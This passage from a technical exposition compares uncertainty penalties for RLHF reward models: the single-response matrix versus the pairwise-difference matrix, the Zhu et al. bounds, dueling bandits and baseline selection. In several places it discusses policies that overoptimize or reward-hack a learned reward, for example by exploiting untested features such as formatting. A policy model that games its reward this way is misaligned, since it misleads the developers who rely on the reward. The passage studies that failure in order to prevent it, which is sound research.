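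The part of the proof about noise still holds for comparisons, where G(ŵ) is a sum of difference vectors d, each multiplied by the gap between the label and its true probability. The bound from the bandit problem applies to this sum if V is the sum of ddᵀ, and it also holds for M with an extra factor of at most √2. Only the curvature step fails, and replacing M with the sum of ddᵀ in that step fixes it.

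M would be the right matrix if annotators rated each response separately, giving a thumbs-up with probability σ(w*·e) and a thumbs-down otherwise. Each embedding would then have its own outcome, as each article does in the bandit problem, and a feature shared by two responses would affect both outcomes.

Even such ratings would not be enough to set a numerical value for b. The slope bound κ applies only if ŵ lies within distance 1 of w*. Li and colleagues guarantee this when the smallest eigenvalue of V is at least 16s²(D + log(1/δ))/κ², where s measures the noise and can be ½ for yes-or-no outcomes. For 4,096-dimensional vectors of length 1 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 1.7 billion observations, even if they cover all directions evenly and κ has its highest possible value, 0.197. Although the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, it doesn't help in choosing b for a dataset of ordinary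 size.

### What M counts as coverage

The failure is easier to see if we describe each pair by its midpoint m = (e_c + e_r)/2 and its difference d. Then e_c = m + d/2 and e_r = m − d/2. Multiplying out and adding gives

e_c e_cᵀ + e_r e_rᵀ = 2mmᵀ + ½ddᵀ,

because the cross terms cancel. Summing over the pairs,

M = λI + 2Σ mmᵀ + ½Σ ddᵀ.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends on each pair's difference d but not on its midpoint m. If we moved every midpoint and kept the differences, the labels would be just as informative about w, but M could change greatly. The term 2Σ mmᵀ therefore adds coverage to M without any information from the labels to support it.

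The identity also yields an inequality between the two scores. With the same λ in both matrices, M equals ½S plus ½λI plus 2Σ mmᵀ, so vᵀMv ≥ ½vᵀSv for every v. Inverting positive definite matrices reverses the order, which gives qᵀM⁻¹q ≤ 2qᵀS⁻¹q and hence

u_M(q) ≤ √2 · u_S(q)

for any query q, where u_S is the score computed with S. The ratio approaches √2 when the midpoints have no component along q and the data outweigh the ridge term.

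There is no bound in the other direction. If n pairs all share a feature with value 1 in both responses, and no other feature varies along with it, a unit query along that feature has u_S = 1/√λ and u_M = 1/√(λ + 2n). The ratio u_S/u_M therefore grows without limit with n. A high M score is reliable evidence that the comparisons constrain the reward weakly, at least relative to the ridge term, but a low M score may mean that annotators have compared responses that differ in the feature many times or never.

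### Quality and formatting

Suppose a two-dimensional embedding records a response's quality and whether the response uses formatting such as headings and lists. The dataset has 100 pairs of responses. In each pair, the quality coordinate is +½ for one response and −½ for the other. In 50 pairs, both responses use formatting, so their formatting coordinate is 1. In the other 50, neither does, so it is 0. The ridge term is 1.

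The diagonal entries of M are 200 × ¼ = 50 for quality and 100 × 1 = 100 for formatting. The off-diagonal entries are zero because the quality values +½ and −½ cancel within each formatted pair. For S, every quality difference has magnitude 1 and every formatting difference is zero.

| Direction | Entry in M | M score | Entry in S | S score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 51 | 0.140 | 101 | 0.0995 |
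| Formatting | 101 | 0.0995 | 1 | 1.0 |

The order reverses, and formatting ranks as the better-known feature under M, even though the 100 labels contain no information about whether people like it. S correctly gives formatting the score of a feature with no data.

Using M instead of S can change which response wins. Let the trained head be (1.5, 0.3), where 1.5 is the learned weight on quality and 0.3 is left over from random initialization. A plain response with embedding (0.5, 0) gets a reward of 0.75, and a slightly worse, formatted response with embedding (0.4, 1) gets 0.90. With γ = 1, subtracting the M scores of 0.07 and 0.11 leaves 0.68 and 0.79, so the formatted response still wins. Subtracting the S scores of 0.05 and 1.00 leaves 0.70 and −0.10, so the plain response wins. If people are indifferent to formatting, the choice based on M is wrong.

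More data of the same kind makes the problem worse by requiring a larger b. Suppose a formatted response has quality 0, and its reward is wrong by 0.3 if the true formatting weight is zero. With 100 pairs, its M score is 0.0995, so the theorem's inequality without the constant requires b to be at least 3. With 10,000 pairs, the error is still 0.3 but the score falls to 0.01, so b must be at least 30. Since b may depend on the dataset, a large enough b always makes the inequality true, but a b that grows with the square root of the number of pairs cancels the apparent gain in certainty from the larger dataset.

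AdvPO's region of plausible heads has the same flaw. With b = 1, the formatting weight can move at most 0.0995 from its fitted value of 0.3, and the quality weight can move at most 0.140 from its own. Yet a formatting weight of −5 or +5 would fit all 100 labels equally well, so even the least favorable head in the region is far too favorable to formatting.

### How far apart the scores are for independent responses

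Pairs in real datasets seldom match this closely. Researchers often produce a pair by drawing two independent responses to a prompt from the same model, in which case we can calculate how M and S differ on average.

For a given prompt, the expected value of ddᵀ is twice the covariance matrix of the embeddings of its responses, since the variances of two independent draws add and their means cancel. Let W be the average of this covariance over prompts, B the covariance of the prompts' mean embeddings, and μ the overall mean embedding. For n pairs,

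E[S] = λI + 2nW,

E[M] = λI + 2n(W + B + μμᵀ).

S thus measures the variation among responses to the same prompt, and M measures the total second moment, which also includes the mean and the variation between prompts.

If each response in the example used the formatting independently half the time, about 50 pairs would differ in formatting. The expected entry in S would be 51 and the score about 0.140, while M would still have an entry of 101 and a score of 0.0995. The scores would then differ by 40 percent rather than by a factor of ten. The gap is larger for features that depend mostly on the prompt. If only 5 percent of the second moment along some direction comes from variation within prompts, and the direction is uncorrelated with the others, the S score is about √20, or 4.5, times the M score. Code blocks, for example, may appear in nearly all responses to programming questions and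 almost no responses to other questions. M then includes many responses with code blocks and many without, but few pairs show whether a code block improves an answer.

The mean term μμᵀ depends on an arbitrary choice of origin. Adding the same vector to every embedding changes M but leaves the difference vectors, and therefore S, unchanged. If we coded formatting as +½ and −½ instead of 1 and 0 in the independent version of the example, the formatting entry in M would fall from 101 to 51, equal to the expected entry in S. The score of a formatted response with quality 0 would fall from 0.0995 to 0.070, and that of a plain response with quality 0 would rise from 0 to 0.070. Subtracting the overall mean from the data and the query removes this dependence but doesn't remove B, so a feature that varies only between prompts still looks well covered.

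### When the single-response score is good enough

M ranks responses correctly if the differences within pairs are spread over the embedding space in the same way as the embeddings themselves. If Σ ddᵀ = c Σ(e_c e_cᵀ + e_r e_rᵀ) for some constant c, then, ignoring the ridge term, the S score of every query is its M score divided by √c. The two scores therefore rank responses identically, and adjusting γ makes the penalties equal.

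The proof needs less than exact proportionality. It is enough that, for some c > 0 and every direction v,

vᵀ(Σ ddᵀ)v ≥ c · vᵀ(Σ(e_c e_cᵀ + e_r e_rᵀ))v.

The curvature then dominates κc times the single-response sum, and the argument gives a valid bound that is 1/√c times as wide as the one for S, again ignoring the ridge term. The largest possible c is 2, which the quality direction alone would give in the example, but the formatting direction lowers it to 0. Developers can compute the best c for their data as the smallest generalized eigenvalue of the two sums. At c = 0.5 the bound is about 1.4 times as wide, so M is a reasonable substitute for S, but at c = 0.01 it is ten times as wide.

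This calculation should include only directions in which the policy's responses to a prompt vary. Otherwise a harmless constant coordinate would make c exactly zero.

M also has the advantage of distinguishing features that are absent from the data from features that are common but untested. If the example had a third coordinate for responses that consist of repeated nonsense, and no response in the dataset had this feature, a unit query along that coordinate would score 1.0 under both matrices. S also assigns 1.0 to formatting, whereas M assigns it 0.0995. The head's weights for the two features are equally uncertain, because no label constrains either. But the two cases may be quite different for the layers below the head. A network whose reward training included no nonsense may embed it in an unsuitable place, and the assumption that the true reward is linear in the embedding is then least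 credible.

The inequality between the scores strengthens this case for M. Any response with an M score of 1.0 has an S score of at least 0.71, so M isn't high for directions that the comparisons cover well. Its mistakes are low scores for directions that they cover poorly. If overoptimization mainly produces text unlike any response in the dataset, a penalty based on M can be effective even though the theorem doesn't support it. This may partly explain why the score did well in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. If the policy instead exaggerates ordinary features such as headings, polite openings or length, the penalty may stay small until the exaggeration goes far beyond anything in the data.

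### Penalizing distance from typical responses

More recent methods also score responses one at a time, but they replace coverage by the preference data with distance from typical output. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes the Mahalanobis distance

√((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where s is the reward model's latent vector for a response. The mean μ and the covariance Σ come from responses written by the supervised fine-tuned model, the policy's starting point. The distance is large if a response deviates from this model's usual output in a direction where that output varies little.

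μ and Σ are computed without the preference pairs. A feature that varies widely in the fine-tuned model's responses therefore gets a small penalty, even if annotators never saw two responses that differed in it, but a feature that annotators compared thousands of times gets a large penalty if the fine-tuned model rarely produces it. Subtracting the mean removes the dependence on the origin, but Σ still combines variation among responses to the same prompt with variation between prompts.

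The problem may be smaller here because the latent vector differs from an ordinary last-layer embedding. The method trains its reward model, InfoRM, with an information bottleneck, a loss term that discourages the latent vector from retaining information about the input unless it helps predict the preference labels. A small nonlinear network then turns the vector into a reward. A feature that never differs within a pair can't help predict which response wins, so the bottleneck encourages the model to discard it. If the model does, the spread of the latent vectors will be closer to the spread of their differences, and a single-response score is adequate when the two spreads are close. This is an inference from the training objective, and comparing the two spreads would test it directly.

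The reported results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward model) were clear outliers in InfoRM's latent space. The same pattern did not appear in standard reward models, so the finding doesn't support using the same distance on a standard reward model's last layer.

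The distance penalty helped more on harmlessness prompts than on helpfulness prompts. In tests with Llama 2 7B and the same InfoRM reward model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the penalty on 28.2 percent of helpfulness prompts and the one trained without it on 24.2 percent, with ties on the rest. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 39.2 and 16.3 percent. GPT-4 both identified the reward-hacked responses and judged the final policies, so any bias in its judgments could affect both sets of results.

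*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the idea of typicality to best-of-n sampling. It subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each candidate's reward. The estimate should be small for responses that the language model typically gives to that prompt and large for atypical ones, because a reward model may be accurate on typical responses but fail on the unusual ones that best-of-n sampling finds. This protects against overoptimization only if the learned reward is accurate on typical responses. In the formatting example, half of all responses use formatting, so formatting does not make a response atypical, but the reward for a formatted response includes a bonus of 0.3 that no annotator's choice supports.

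## Scoring a response by the differences between compared responses

A score built from the difference matrix S treats a direction as well covered only if annotators have compared responses that differ along it. Much of the theory comes from research on dueling bandits, which Zhu and colleagues adapted to reward models trained on a fixed set of comparisons.

### Learning from duels

In a dueling bandit problem, a program repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. The news site from the previous section would show each visitor two articles and record which one the visitor prefers, without learning how much the visitor likes either. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) gives web search and restaurant recommendations as applications, since people often compare options more reliably than they rate them. The program must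 still collect as much reward as possible. Its regret in each round is the reward of the best option minus the average reward of the two it picked.

Suppose each option has a feature vector x and a reward w*·x. Under the Bradley-Terry model, option x beats option y with probability σ(w*·(x − y)). This is the ordinary logistic bandit model with x − y in place of a single option's vector. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the ordinary version, where each option has its own outcome, such as a click, and the data matrix is a sum of xxᵀ. If we substitute x − y for x, the matrix becomes a sum of (x − y)(x − y)ᵀ, and logistic regression still estimates w*.

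The rule for picking options does not carry over. Saha (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*, points out that an ordinary bandit algorithm would look for the pair whose first option is most likely to win. It would settle on the best option against the worst, so half its picks would be as bad as possible. Saha's first algorithm instead keeps the options that could still be the best and, among them, picks the pair with the largest

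√((x − y)ᵀV⁻¹(x − y)),

where V is the sum of (x − y)(x − y)ᵀ over past duels. This is the uncertainty score with a difference as the query and S, without its ridge term, as the data matrix. To make V invertible, the algorithm starts with random duels until the smallest eigenvalue of V is at least 1.

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) extended this line of work to comparisons of trajectories. When a trajectory's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards, the difference vector is the sum of one trajectory's step features minus the sum of the other's.

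Ben Yahmed and colleagues drop the assumption that rewards are linear but still measure uncertainty over pairs. They consider all the reward functions that fit the data well and measure how much these functions disagree, at most, about the reward gap between two options. This uncertainty is zero when an option is compared with itself, even if that option has never been compared with anything. They note that the corresponding term in standard bandits usually adds up the uncertainties of individual options.

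### How far the fitted head can be from the true one

Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is w*·e(x,y), where the embedding e is known and fixed. They limit the length of embeddings to L and of candidate heads to B, and assume that annotators' labels are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model. They also require each head's weights to sum to zero, which removes the prompt offset when every answer has its own coordinate. The proof of the central lemma needs only the limits on length.

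That result, Lemma 3.1, bounds the error of the fitted head ŵ. Zhu and colleagues divide the difference matrix by the number of pairs n. After multiplying by n, so that the matrix is S as defined here, the lemma states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

√((ŵ−w*)ᵀS(ŵ−w*)) ≤ C √((D + log(1/δ))/κ² + λB²),

where D is the embedding dimension, C is an unspecified constant and κ is the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward gaps. (Zhu and colleagues write γ for κ.)

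The proof begins with the curvature step that fails for the single-response matrix M. This step holds here because the loss and the data matrix contain the same vectors, so the curvature of the loss in any direction is at least κ times the value of Σ ddᵀ in that direction.

The fitted head minimizes the loss, so its loss is no higher than that of w*. Let h be the gradient at w* and Δ = ŵ − w*. Because the loss curves upward, it can fall below its value at w* only if

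(κ/2) Δᵀ(Σ ddᵀ)Δ ≤ −h·Δ ≤ √(hᵀS⁻¹h) · √(ΔᵀSΔ).

The gradient h is a sum of difference vectors, each multiplied by the gap between a label and its true probability. These gaps have mean zero and never exceed 1 in size, so with probability at least 1 − δ, hᵀS⁻¹h is at most a constant times (D + log(1/δ)). Dividing by κ and allowing for the ridge term gives the lemma. The same argument applies, with a small extra term, to a head that has not quite reached the minimum.

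For a fixed ridge term, n does not appear on the right-hand side. More comparisons along a direction reduce its score, while the multiplier stays the same. In the previous section's formatting example, the multiplier for M had to rise from 3 to 30 as the dataset grew from 100 to 10,000 pairs. With S, the formatted response keeps a score of about 1, so a multiplier of 0.3 covers its error at both dataset sizes.

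### Choosing a policy by its lowest plausible reward

Let b be the right-hand side of the lemma. The confidence set

(w − ŵ)ᵀS(w − ŵ) ≤ b²

contains the true head with probability at least 1 − δ. Like AdvPO, but with S in place of M, pessimistic maximum likelihood chooses the policy with the highest value under its least favorable head in this set. Ignoring the limit on the head's length, a policy with average embedding g gets the value

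g·ŵ − b√(gᵀS⁻¹g).

Both methods also allow the developer to subtract a reference vector from g, which the next section discusses.

Theorem 3.2 bounds the suboptimality of the chosen policy, meaning the average true reward it loses relative to the best policy. The loss is at most a constant times b√(g*ᵀS⁻¹g*), where g* is the best policy's average embedding. To prove this, Zhu and colleagues split the loss into three parts:

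- the best policy's true value minus its pessimistic value;
- the best policy's pessimistic value minus that of the chosen policy, which cannot be positive because the algorithm picked the highest pessimistic value;
- the chosen policy's pessimistic value minus its true value, which cannot be positive if the confidence set contains the true head.

Only the best policy's uncertainty remains, so the comparisons need to cover good responses but can leave the rewards of bad ones almost undetermined. The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so the pessimistic choice does nearly as well as every policy the data cover well. Zhu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. Across problems with the same coverage of the best policy, no method can achieve a better worst-case rate than √(D/n), apart from constant factors.

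The theorem assumes the algorithm finds the exact maximum over policies. Zhu and colleagues leave open how the result extends to ordinary RLHF, where a developer fine-tunes an existing policy with a KL term and the embedding may change.

### One misleading label

Theorem 3.9 shows that plain maximum likelihood can fail at any sample size. Four answers have the embeddings and true rewards shown in the table below, and the true head is (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Annotators compare a₁ with a₂ in all but one of the n comparisons, and a₂ with a₃ in the last one. They never compare a₄, the best answer, with any other answer.

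The first weight depends on the single comparison of a₂ with a₃. Although a₃ is better by 1 point, a₂ wins with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27 percent. If a₂ wins, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the limit on the head's length allows. The policy then picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1 point compared with a₄. Extra comparisons of a₁ with a₂ don't help, because the two differ only in the second coordinate. The theorem gives an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n > 1. In large samples the loss is about 0.27, since the bad label is enough to cause the mistake.

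The table shows this case for n = 1,000, a length limit of 2, a ridge term of 1 and a fitted second weight equal to its true value of 0.1. The fitted head is then about (1.36, 0.10, −1.46). The penalized reward subtracts 3 times the S score.

| Answer | Embedding | True reward | Fitted reward | S score | Penalized reward | M score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 0.708 | −0.66 | 0.032 |
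| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 0.707 | −0.76 | 0.032 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.005 | 0.045 |

The penalty restores a₄ to first place, narrowly ahead of a₃. If the second weight had been slightly lower, the policy would have picked a₃ and lost only 0.1. As n grows, the score of a₄ shrinks and this error becomes rarer. The theorem bounds the pessimistic policy's loss by C log(1/δ)/√n with probability at least 1 − δ. Zhu and colleagues simulated the example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each sample size 100 times, and the two methods behaved as the theorem predicts.

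The multiplier matters even with the right matrix. With a multiplier of 1, subtracting the S score leaves a₁ at 0.75, still far ahead, and a₄ overtakes it only when the multiplier exceeds about 2.

With M, no multiplier would put a₄ ahead of a₁. Answers a₁ and a₂ each appear in about 1,000 pairs, so M assigns them lower scores than a₄, and a larger multiplier widens the lead of a₁ over a₄. Zhu and colleagues do not try this calculation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* starts its derivation with the difference matrix, then makes further assumptions that let it replace that matrix with a sum of eeᵀ over responses from the supervised fine-tuned model. In an example like this one, its guarantee would depend entirely on those assumptions.

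The construction is artificial because it relies on a single label, but it only requires a dataset to grow without adding comparisons along some direction that matters. That can happen when a developer keeps collecting pairs from the same model with the same instructions.

### Why developers tune the radius

The radius b of the confidence set also multiplies the penalty, and it is inversely proportional to the smallest slope κ when the ridge term is small. Lemma 3.1 gives κ as 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)), but the exponents should contain 2LB, as they do in its proof, because two rewards that each lie between −LB and LB can differ by 2LB. Zhu and colleagues also use 2LB in their theorem for rankings split into pairs, which covers ordinary comparisons as a special case.

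| LB | 1/κ as the lemma states it | 1/κ as in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 57 |
| 3 | 22 | 405 |
| 5 | 150 | 22,000 |

Leaving out C and the ridge term, the radius for a 4,096-dimensional embedding with LB = 5 and δ = 0.05 is about 9,600 using the stated slope and 1.4 million using the corrected one. Even with the smaller radius, a response with a score of 0.01 would receive a penalty of 96, although all rewards lie between −5 and 5.

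The ridge term that Zhu and colleagues suggest is just as impractical at this scale. Converted for use with the sum Σ ddᵀ, it is (D + log(1/δ))/(B²κ²), which is 3.7 million for L = 1 and B = 5, even with the stated slope. The eigenvalues of Σ ddᵀ for 500,000 pairs sum to at most 2 million, so the ridge term would outweigh all the data.

The bound is this loose because it treats every comparison as if it had the most lopsided odds possible. Faury and colleagues avoid this in the ordinary logistic bandit by weighting each term of the matrix by the local slope of σ, as the Fisher information does. Earlier algorithms had regret proportional to √T/κ after T rounds. In their better algorithm, 1/κ multiplies only a term that grows with (log T)². However, they measure regret in click probabilities, which hardly change where σ is flat. An uncertainty penalty concerns the reward itself, which is harder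 to determine where σ is flat.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues obtain a similar improvement for duels with regret measured in rewards. The main term of their bound depends on the slope at the best choice. A learner that does well ends up comparing good options with each other, so the odds are nearly even and the slope is close to its maximum of ¼. A developer with a stored dataset can't choose the comparisons this way and has to work with whatever odds the pairs have.

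The theory therefore supports the shape of the penalty but gives no usable size for it, so developers tune b, as Zhang and colleagues did for AdvPO. Hahami and colleagues avoid this search by tying the penalty on the variance to the KL coefficient, but the variance must then be in actual reward units. That variance is about four times the squared S score for evenly matched pairs and more than that for lopsided pairs.

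### Rankings of three or more responses

Annotators sometimes rank K responses to a prompt instead of comparing two. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

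For rankings, Zhu and colleagues build the difference matrix from all K(K−1)/2 pairs in each ranking. There is no need to form the pairs one by one, because

Σ_{j<k} (e_j − e_k)(e_j − e_k)ᵀ = K Σ_j (e_j − ē)(e_j − ē)ᵀ,

where ē is the average embedding of the K responses. For nine responses, this replaces 36 outer products with nine.

Counting every pair as a separate comparison exaggerates the evidence, since the pairs in a ranking share responses. If the responses are evenly matched, the Plackett-Luce model gives a full ranking of K responses the same information as 2(K − H_K) average comparisons, where H_K = 1 + ½ + … + 1/K. A ranking of four responses is then equivalent to 3.8 comparisons rather than 6, and a ranking of nine to 12.3 rather than 36. The plain sum over pairs makes the scores too small by a factor of 1.25 for four responses and 1.7 for nine. If all rankings have the same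 length, tuning the radius compensates for this factor. In a dataset that mixes lengths, each ranking needs its own weight, or the prompts with long rankings will look too well covered.

InstructGPT's developers trained on the separate pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that this method also converges to the true head, but that maximizing the Plackett-Luce likelihood is more efficient in large samples. In their simulations with rankings of four and nine responses, the Plackett-Luce likelihood gave smaller errors, and its advantage was greater for nine. Larger sets may bring little benefit if annotators name only the winner of each set, because Saha proves that the best possible regret then grows as √(DT) regardless of set size.

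### Rewards that are not linear

If training also changes the layers below the head, the reward is a nonlinear function of the network's parameters θ. A small change in θ alters the reward by approximately the gradient ∇r(x,y) times that change, so the gradient takes the place of the embedding. The difference vector becomes

∇r(x, chosen) − ∇r(x, rejected).

The gradient with respect to the weights of a linear head is e(x,y), so the ordinary matrix S is the part of the larger gradient matrix that belongs to the last layer.

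Zhu and colleagues extend their lemma to this case, but the bound gains a term that depends on how strongly the reward curves as θ changes. This term doesn't shrink with more comparisons, and they leave open how to remove it. Their matrix also uses gradients at the true parameters, so a developer would have to use gradients at the fitted parameters instead.

Verma and colleagues, in *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024), study networks wide enough that the reward is almost linear in the parameters. They train the network with the cross-entropy loss on the outcomes of duels, pick the option with the highest predicted reward, and then choose its opponent using a bonus for uncertainty. Their regret bound replaces the number of parameters with a smaller effective dimension but, according to Ben Yahmed and colleagues, still contains the factor 1/κ.

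The full gradient matrix for a language model with 7 billion parameters would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. Restricting the matrix to a 4,096-dimensional last layer reduces it to 17 million entries, which makes the calculation feasible.

### Computing S and the score from a stored dataset

The example below assumes 500,000 pairs, responses of 500 tokens and a reward model with 7 billion parameters and a 4,096-dimensional last layer.

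1. Run the finished reward model on both responses of every pair, with dropout switched off and the same prompt format as in training. Save the vector that enters the linear head. This takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations, or five hours on a processor that sustains 400 trillion per second. As a check, multiply the saved vectors by w and compare the results with the model's rewards.

2. Subtract the rejected embedding from the chosen one. Storing all the differences in 16-bit precision takes 4.1 gigabytes, but there is no need to keep them after the next step.

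3. Stack a few thousand differences at a time as the rows of a matrix X, and add XᵀX to a running total. The whole sum takes about 8 trillion multiplications, a matter of seconds on a graphics processor. The total stays at 134 megabytes however many pairs there are.

4. Add λ to the diagonal and compute the Cholesky factorization S = TTᵀ, where T is a triangular matrix. This takes roughly 11 billion multiplications and happens once.

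5. For each query q, solve Tz = q. The length of z is the uncertainty score. A solution takes about 8 million multiplications, half as many as multiplying by a stored inverse. To compare two candidate responses, use their embedding difference as q. To score one response, subtract a baseline first.

Low precision can make an untested direction look covered. The 16-bit format bfloat16 represents numbers between 1 and 2 in steps of 1/128. If a coordinate takes values in that range, rounding errors can add about 5 to its diagonal entry over 500,000 pairs. With a ridge term of 1, an untested direction would then have a score of 0.4 instead of 1. Converting the saved vectors to higher precision before subtracting doesn't recover the lost digits, so it is safer to run at least the final layers in 32-bit precision.

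The training pairs provide another check. Every difference vector in the sum has a score below 1, and the squared scores of all the pairs add up to the effective number of directions, Σ s/(s+λ), where s runs over the eigenvalues of Σ ddᵀ. That number can't exceed 4,096, so the root-mean-square score of the 500,000 pairs is at most about 0.09. A difference between two policy responses that scores 0.5 is therefore far above the score of a typical training pair.

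With fewer pairs than dimensions, a smaller matrix gives the same score. If X contains all n differences as rows, then

qᵀS⁻¹q = [q·q − (Xq)ᵀ(λI + XXᵀ)⁻¹(Xq)] / λ.

For 1,000 pairs, XXᵀ takes up only 8 megabytes.

The score can also guide data collection. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking annotators to compare the pair of responses whose difference has the highest score. The developer can then add the difference vectors of the newly labeled pairs to S and repeat the factorization. If the developer also uses the new labels to retrain the layers below the head, all the embeddings change, and the calculation must start again from the first step.

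## Choosing the response to subtract before applying a penalty

A single response's embedding contains many features that the compared responses share. These features count as untested under the difference matrix S, so they can dominate the response's uncertainty score. A penalty based on S therefore needs a baseline to subtract from the embedding, which can be another response's embedding or an average of several. The choice of baseline affects the ranking of responses and the penalty's guarantee.

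### Two responses with a shared coordinate

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with one prompt and two responses, whose embeddings are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference vector is (0, 1). After one comparison and with a ridge term of 0.01, S is diagonal with entries 0.01 and 1.01. The first response has the score

√(1/0.01 + 1/1.01) = √(100 + 0.99) = 10.05.

Nearly all of this comes from the first coordinate, where the two responses are identical. Comparing the same two responses more times reduces only the 0.99, and a smaller ridge term raises the 100 without limit. Subtracting the second response leaves the query (0, 1), which scores 0.995.

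The subtraction does not favor any policy. If two policies have average embeddings g₁ and g₂, then (g₁ − v)·w − (g₂ − v)·w equals g₁·w − g₂·w for every head w and every vector v, which Zhu and colleagues call the reference vector. Their bound on the loss of the pessimistic policy holds for any v, with the score of g* − v in place of the score of g*, so a good choice of v tightens the bound.

The single-response matrix M doesn't have this problem, because the shared coordinate counts as covered under M. For the same pair and ridge term, the two responses have scores of 0.995 and 0.990. A developer who switches from M to S therefore has to change the query too. Changing only the query isn't enough, because the score under M can still be low for a difference in formatting that no comparison has tested.

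### Why the shared part does not cancel

When every response to a prompt has a score of about 10, the part they share shrinks the differences between their scores, because it is added before the square root is taken. A constant penalty would instead cancel when the responses are compared.

Suppose two responses to a prompt have squared scores of 100.1 and 100.9, of which 100 comes from what they share. The scores are 10.005 and 10.045, only 0.04 apart. Without the shared 100, they are 0.32 and 0.95, or 0.63 apart. If the rewards are 2.0 and 2.3 and γ = 1, the second response wins by 0.26 with the shared part but loses by 0.33 without it.

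Raising γ about 16-fold would restore the gap for this prompt. On a prompt with a shared part of 25, however, the same two responses' standard deviations would differ by 0.08 and γ would need to rise 8-fold, so no single γ suits both prompts. Subtracting the variance instead of the standard deviation helps more, because the shared part then cancels (100.9 − 100.1 = 0.9 − 0.1). This works only if the comparisons cover every direction in which the responses differ.

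When the responses also differ in an untested direction, a single-response query can reward the change. In the example from Zhu and colleagues, a new response with the embedding (0.9, 0) has an uncertainty score of 9, and the familiar response (1, 0) has a score of 10. With γ = 1, the new response gains 1 point over the familiar one because it lies closer to the origin, even though no comparison has tested the coordinate along which it moved. The variance penalty increases this gain to 19 points. After subtracting (1, 0) from both, the new response scores 1 and the familiar one 0, so the penalty counts against the new response.

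### Which baseline to use

The simplest baseline is one constant vector for all prompts. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common embedding in the data. A constant removes whatever all embeddings share, but leaves the part that depends on the prompt. If an untested coordinate is +1 for half of the prompts and −1 for the other half, its mean is 0, so subtracting the mean leaves it unchanged. With a ridge term of 0.01, every response still has an uncertainty score of at least 10.

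In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) subtract the average embedding of responses from a reference policy, typically the model before reinforcement learning. Their algorithm for a fixed dataset averages over both prompts and responses, so it too subtracts the same vector for every prompt. Their algorithm for collecting new labels subtracts a separate vector for each prompt. It trains a second policy to differ from the current one in embedding directions that the existing data covers poorly, within a limit on KL divergence, and annotators compare the two policies' responses. The analysis assumes a linear reward with fixed embeddings. For neural networks in general, they consider uncertainty estimation an open problem and use heuristics such as ensembles.

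AdvPO pairs each prompt with its own reference response. Zhang and colleagues allow any acceptable answer, such as one that annotators preferred or one from the supervised fine-tuned model. In their experiments with a gold reward model, they used the chosen response from the dataset, which is available only for prompts in that dataset. If another model wrote the chosen response, all the policy's answers may differ from it in the same untested aspects of style, and these differences would again have a large part in common.

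A sample from the starting policy avoids most of that difference in style, but a single sample is noisy. If the candidate and the baseline are independent draws from the same policy, the expected squared score is twice what it would be if the policy's exact mean for that prompt were subtracted instead. Averaging K baseline draws lowers this factor to 1 + 1/K, or 1.125 for eight draws. Averaging also reduces the effect of an unusual draw. If the only baseline response contains an untested feature, every ordinary candidate gets a high score, and a candidate that shares the feature gets a low one.

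Some reinforcement learning algorithms, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), draw several responses to each prompt, so subtracting the group's mean embedding requires no extra responses. But this mean changes as the policy changes. Suppose that seven of eight responses contain an untested feature, that the responses are otherwise identical and that the ridge term is 1. Each of the seven differs from the mean by 1/8 and has an uncertainty of 0.125, while the response without the feature differs by 7/8 and has an uncertainty of 0.875. The penalty therefore pushes the policy toward the untested feature. Once all eight responses contain it, the penalty is zero.

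If the baseline is the starting policy and that policy never produces the feature, the seven responses score 1 and the plain one scores 0. A reasonable default for reinforcement learning is therefore the mean of several responses per prompt from the starting policy, which the developer can compute once before training. For 33,000 prompts with eight responses each, this takes 264,000 passes through the reward model, about a quarter of the number needed to build S from 500,000 pairs. Generating the responses takes additional compute. In best-of-n sampling from the starting policy itself, the group mean works well unless most of the candidates share an untested feature.

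### What a reference policy guarantees

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a pessimistic method needs a reference at all. Their algorithm does not assume a linear reward. It keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood on the comparisons is close to the best, then looks for the policy with the highest value of

min over these r of (E_π[r] − E_ref[r]),

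where the two terms are the average rewards of the policy and of a reference distribution. The comparisons limit how wrong a reward function can be about the gap between two responses, but not about the reward of one response. Without the second term, the minimum would also reflect how far the zero point could shift.

Their measure of coverage follows the same logic. For a target policy that the algorithm should match, the coefficient C is the largest value, over all candidate reward functions, of

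(average error in the target's lead over the reference) / (root-mean-square error in the gaps between compared responses),

or zero if that value is negative. Suppose some reward function is almost right about every compared pair but badly wrong about the target's lead. C is then large, and the data say little about whether the target beats the reference.

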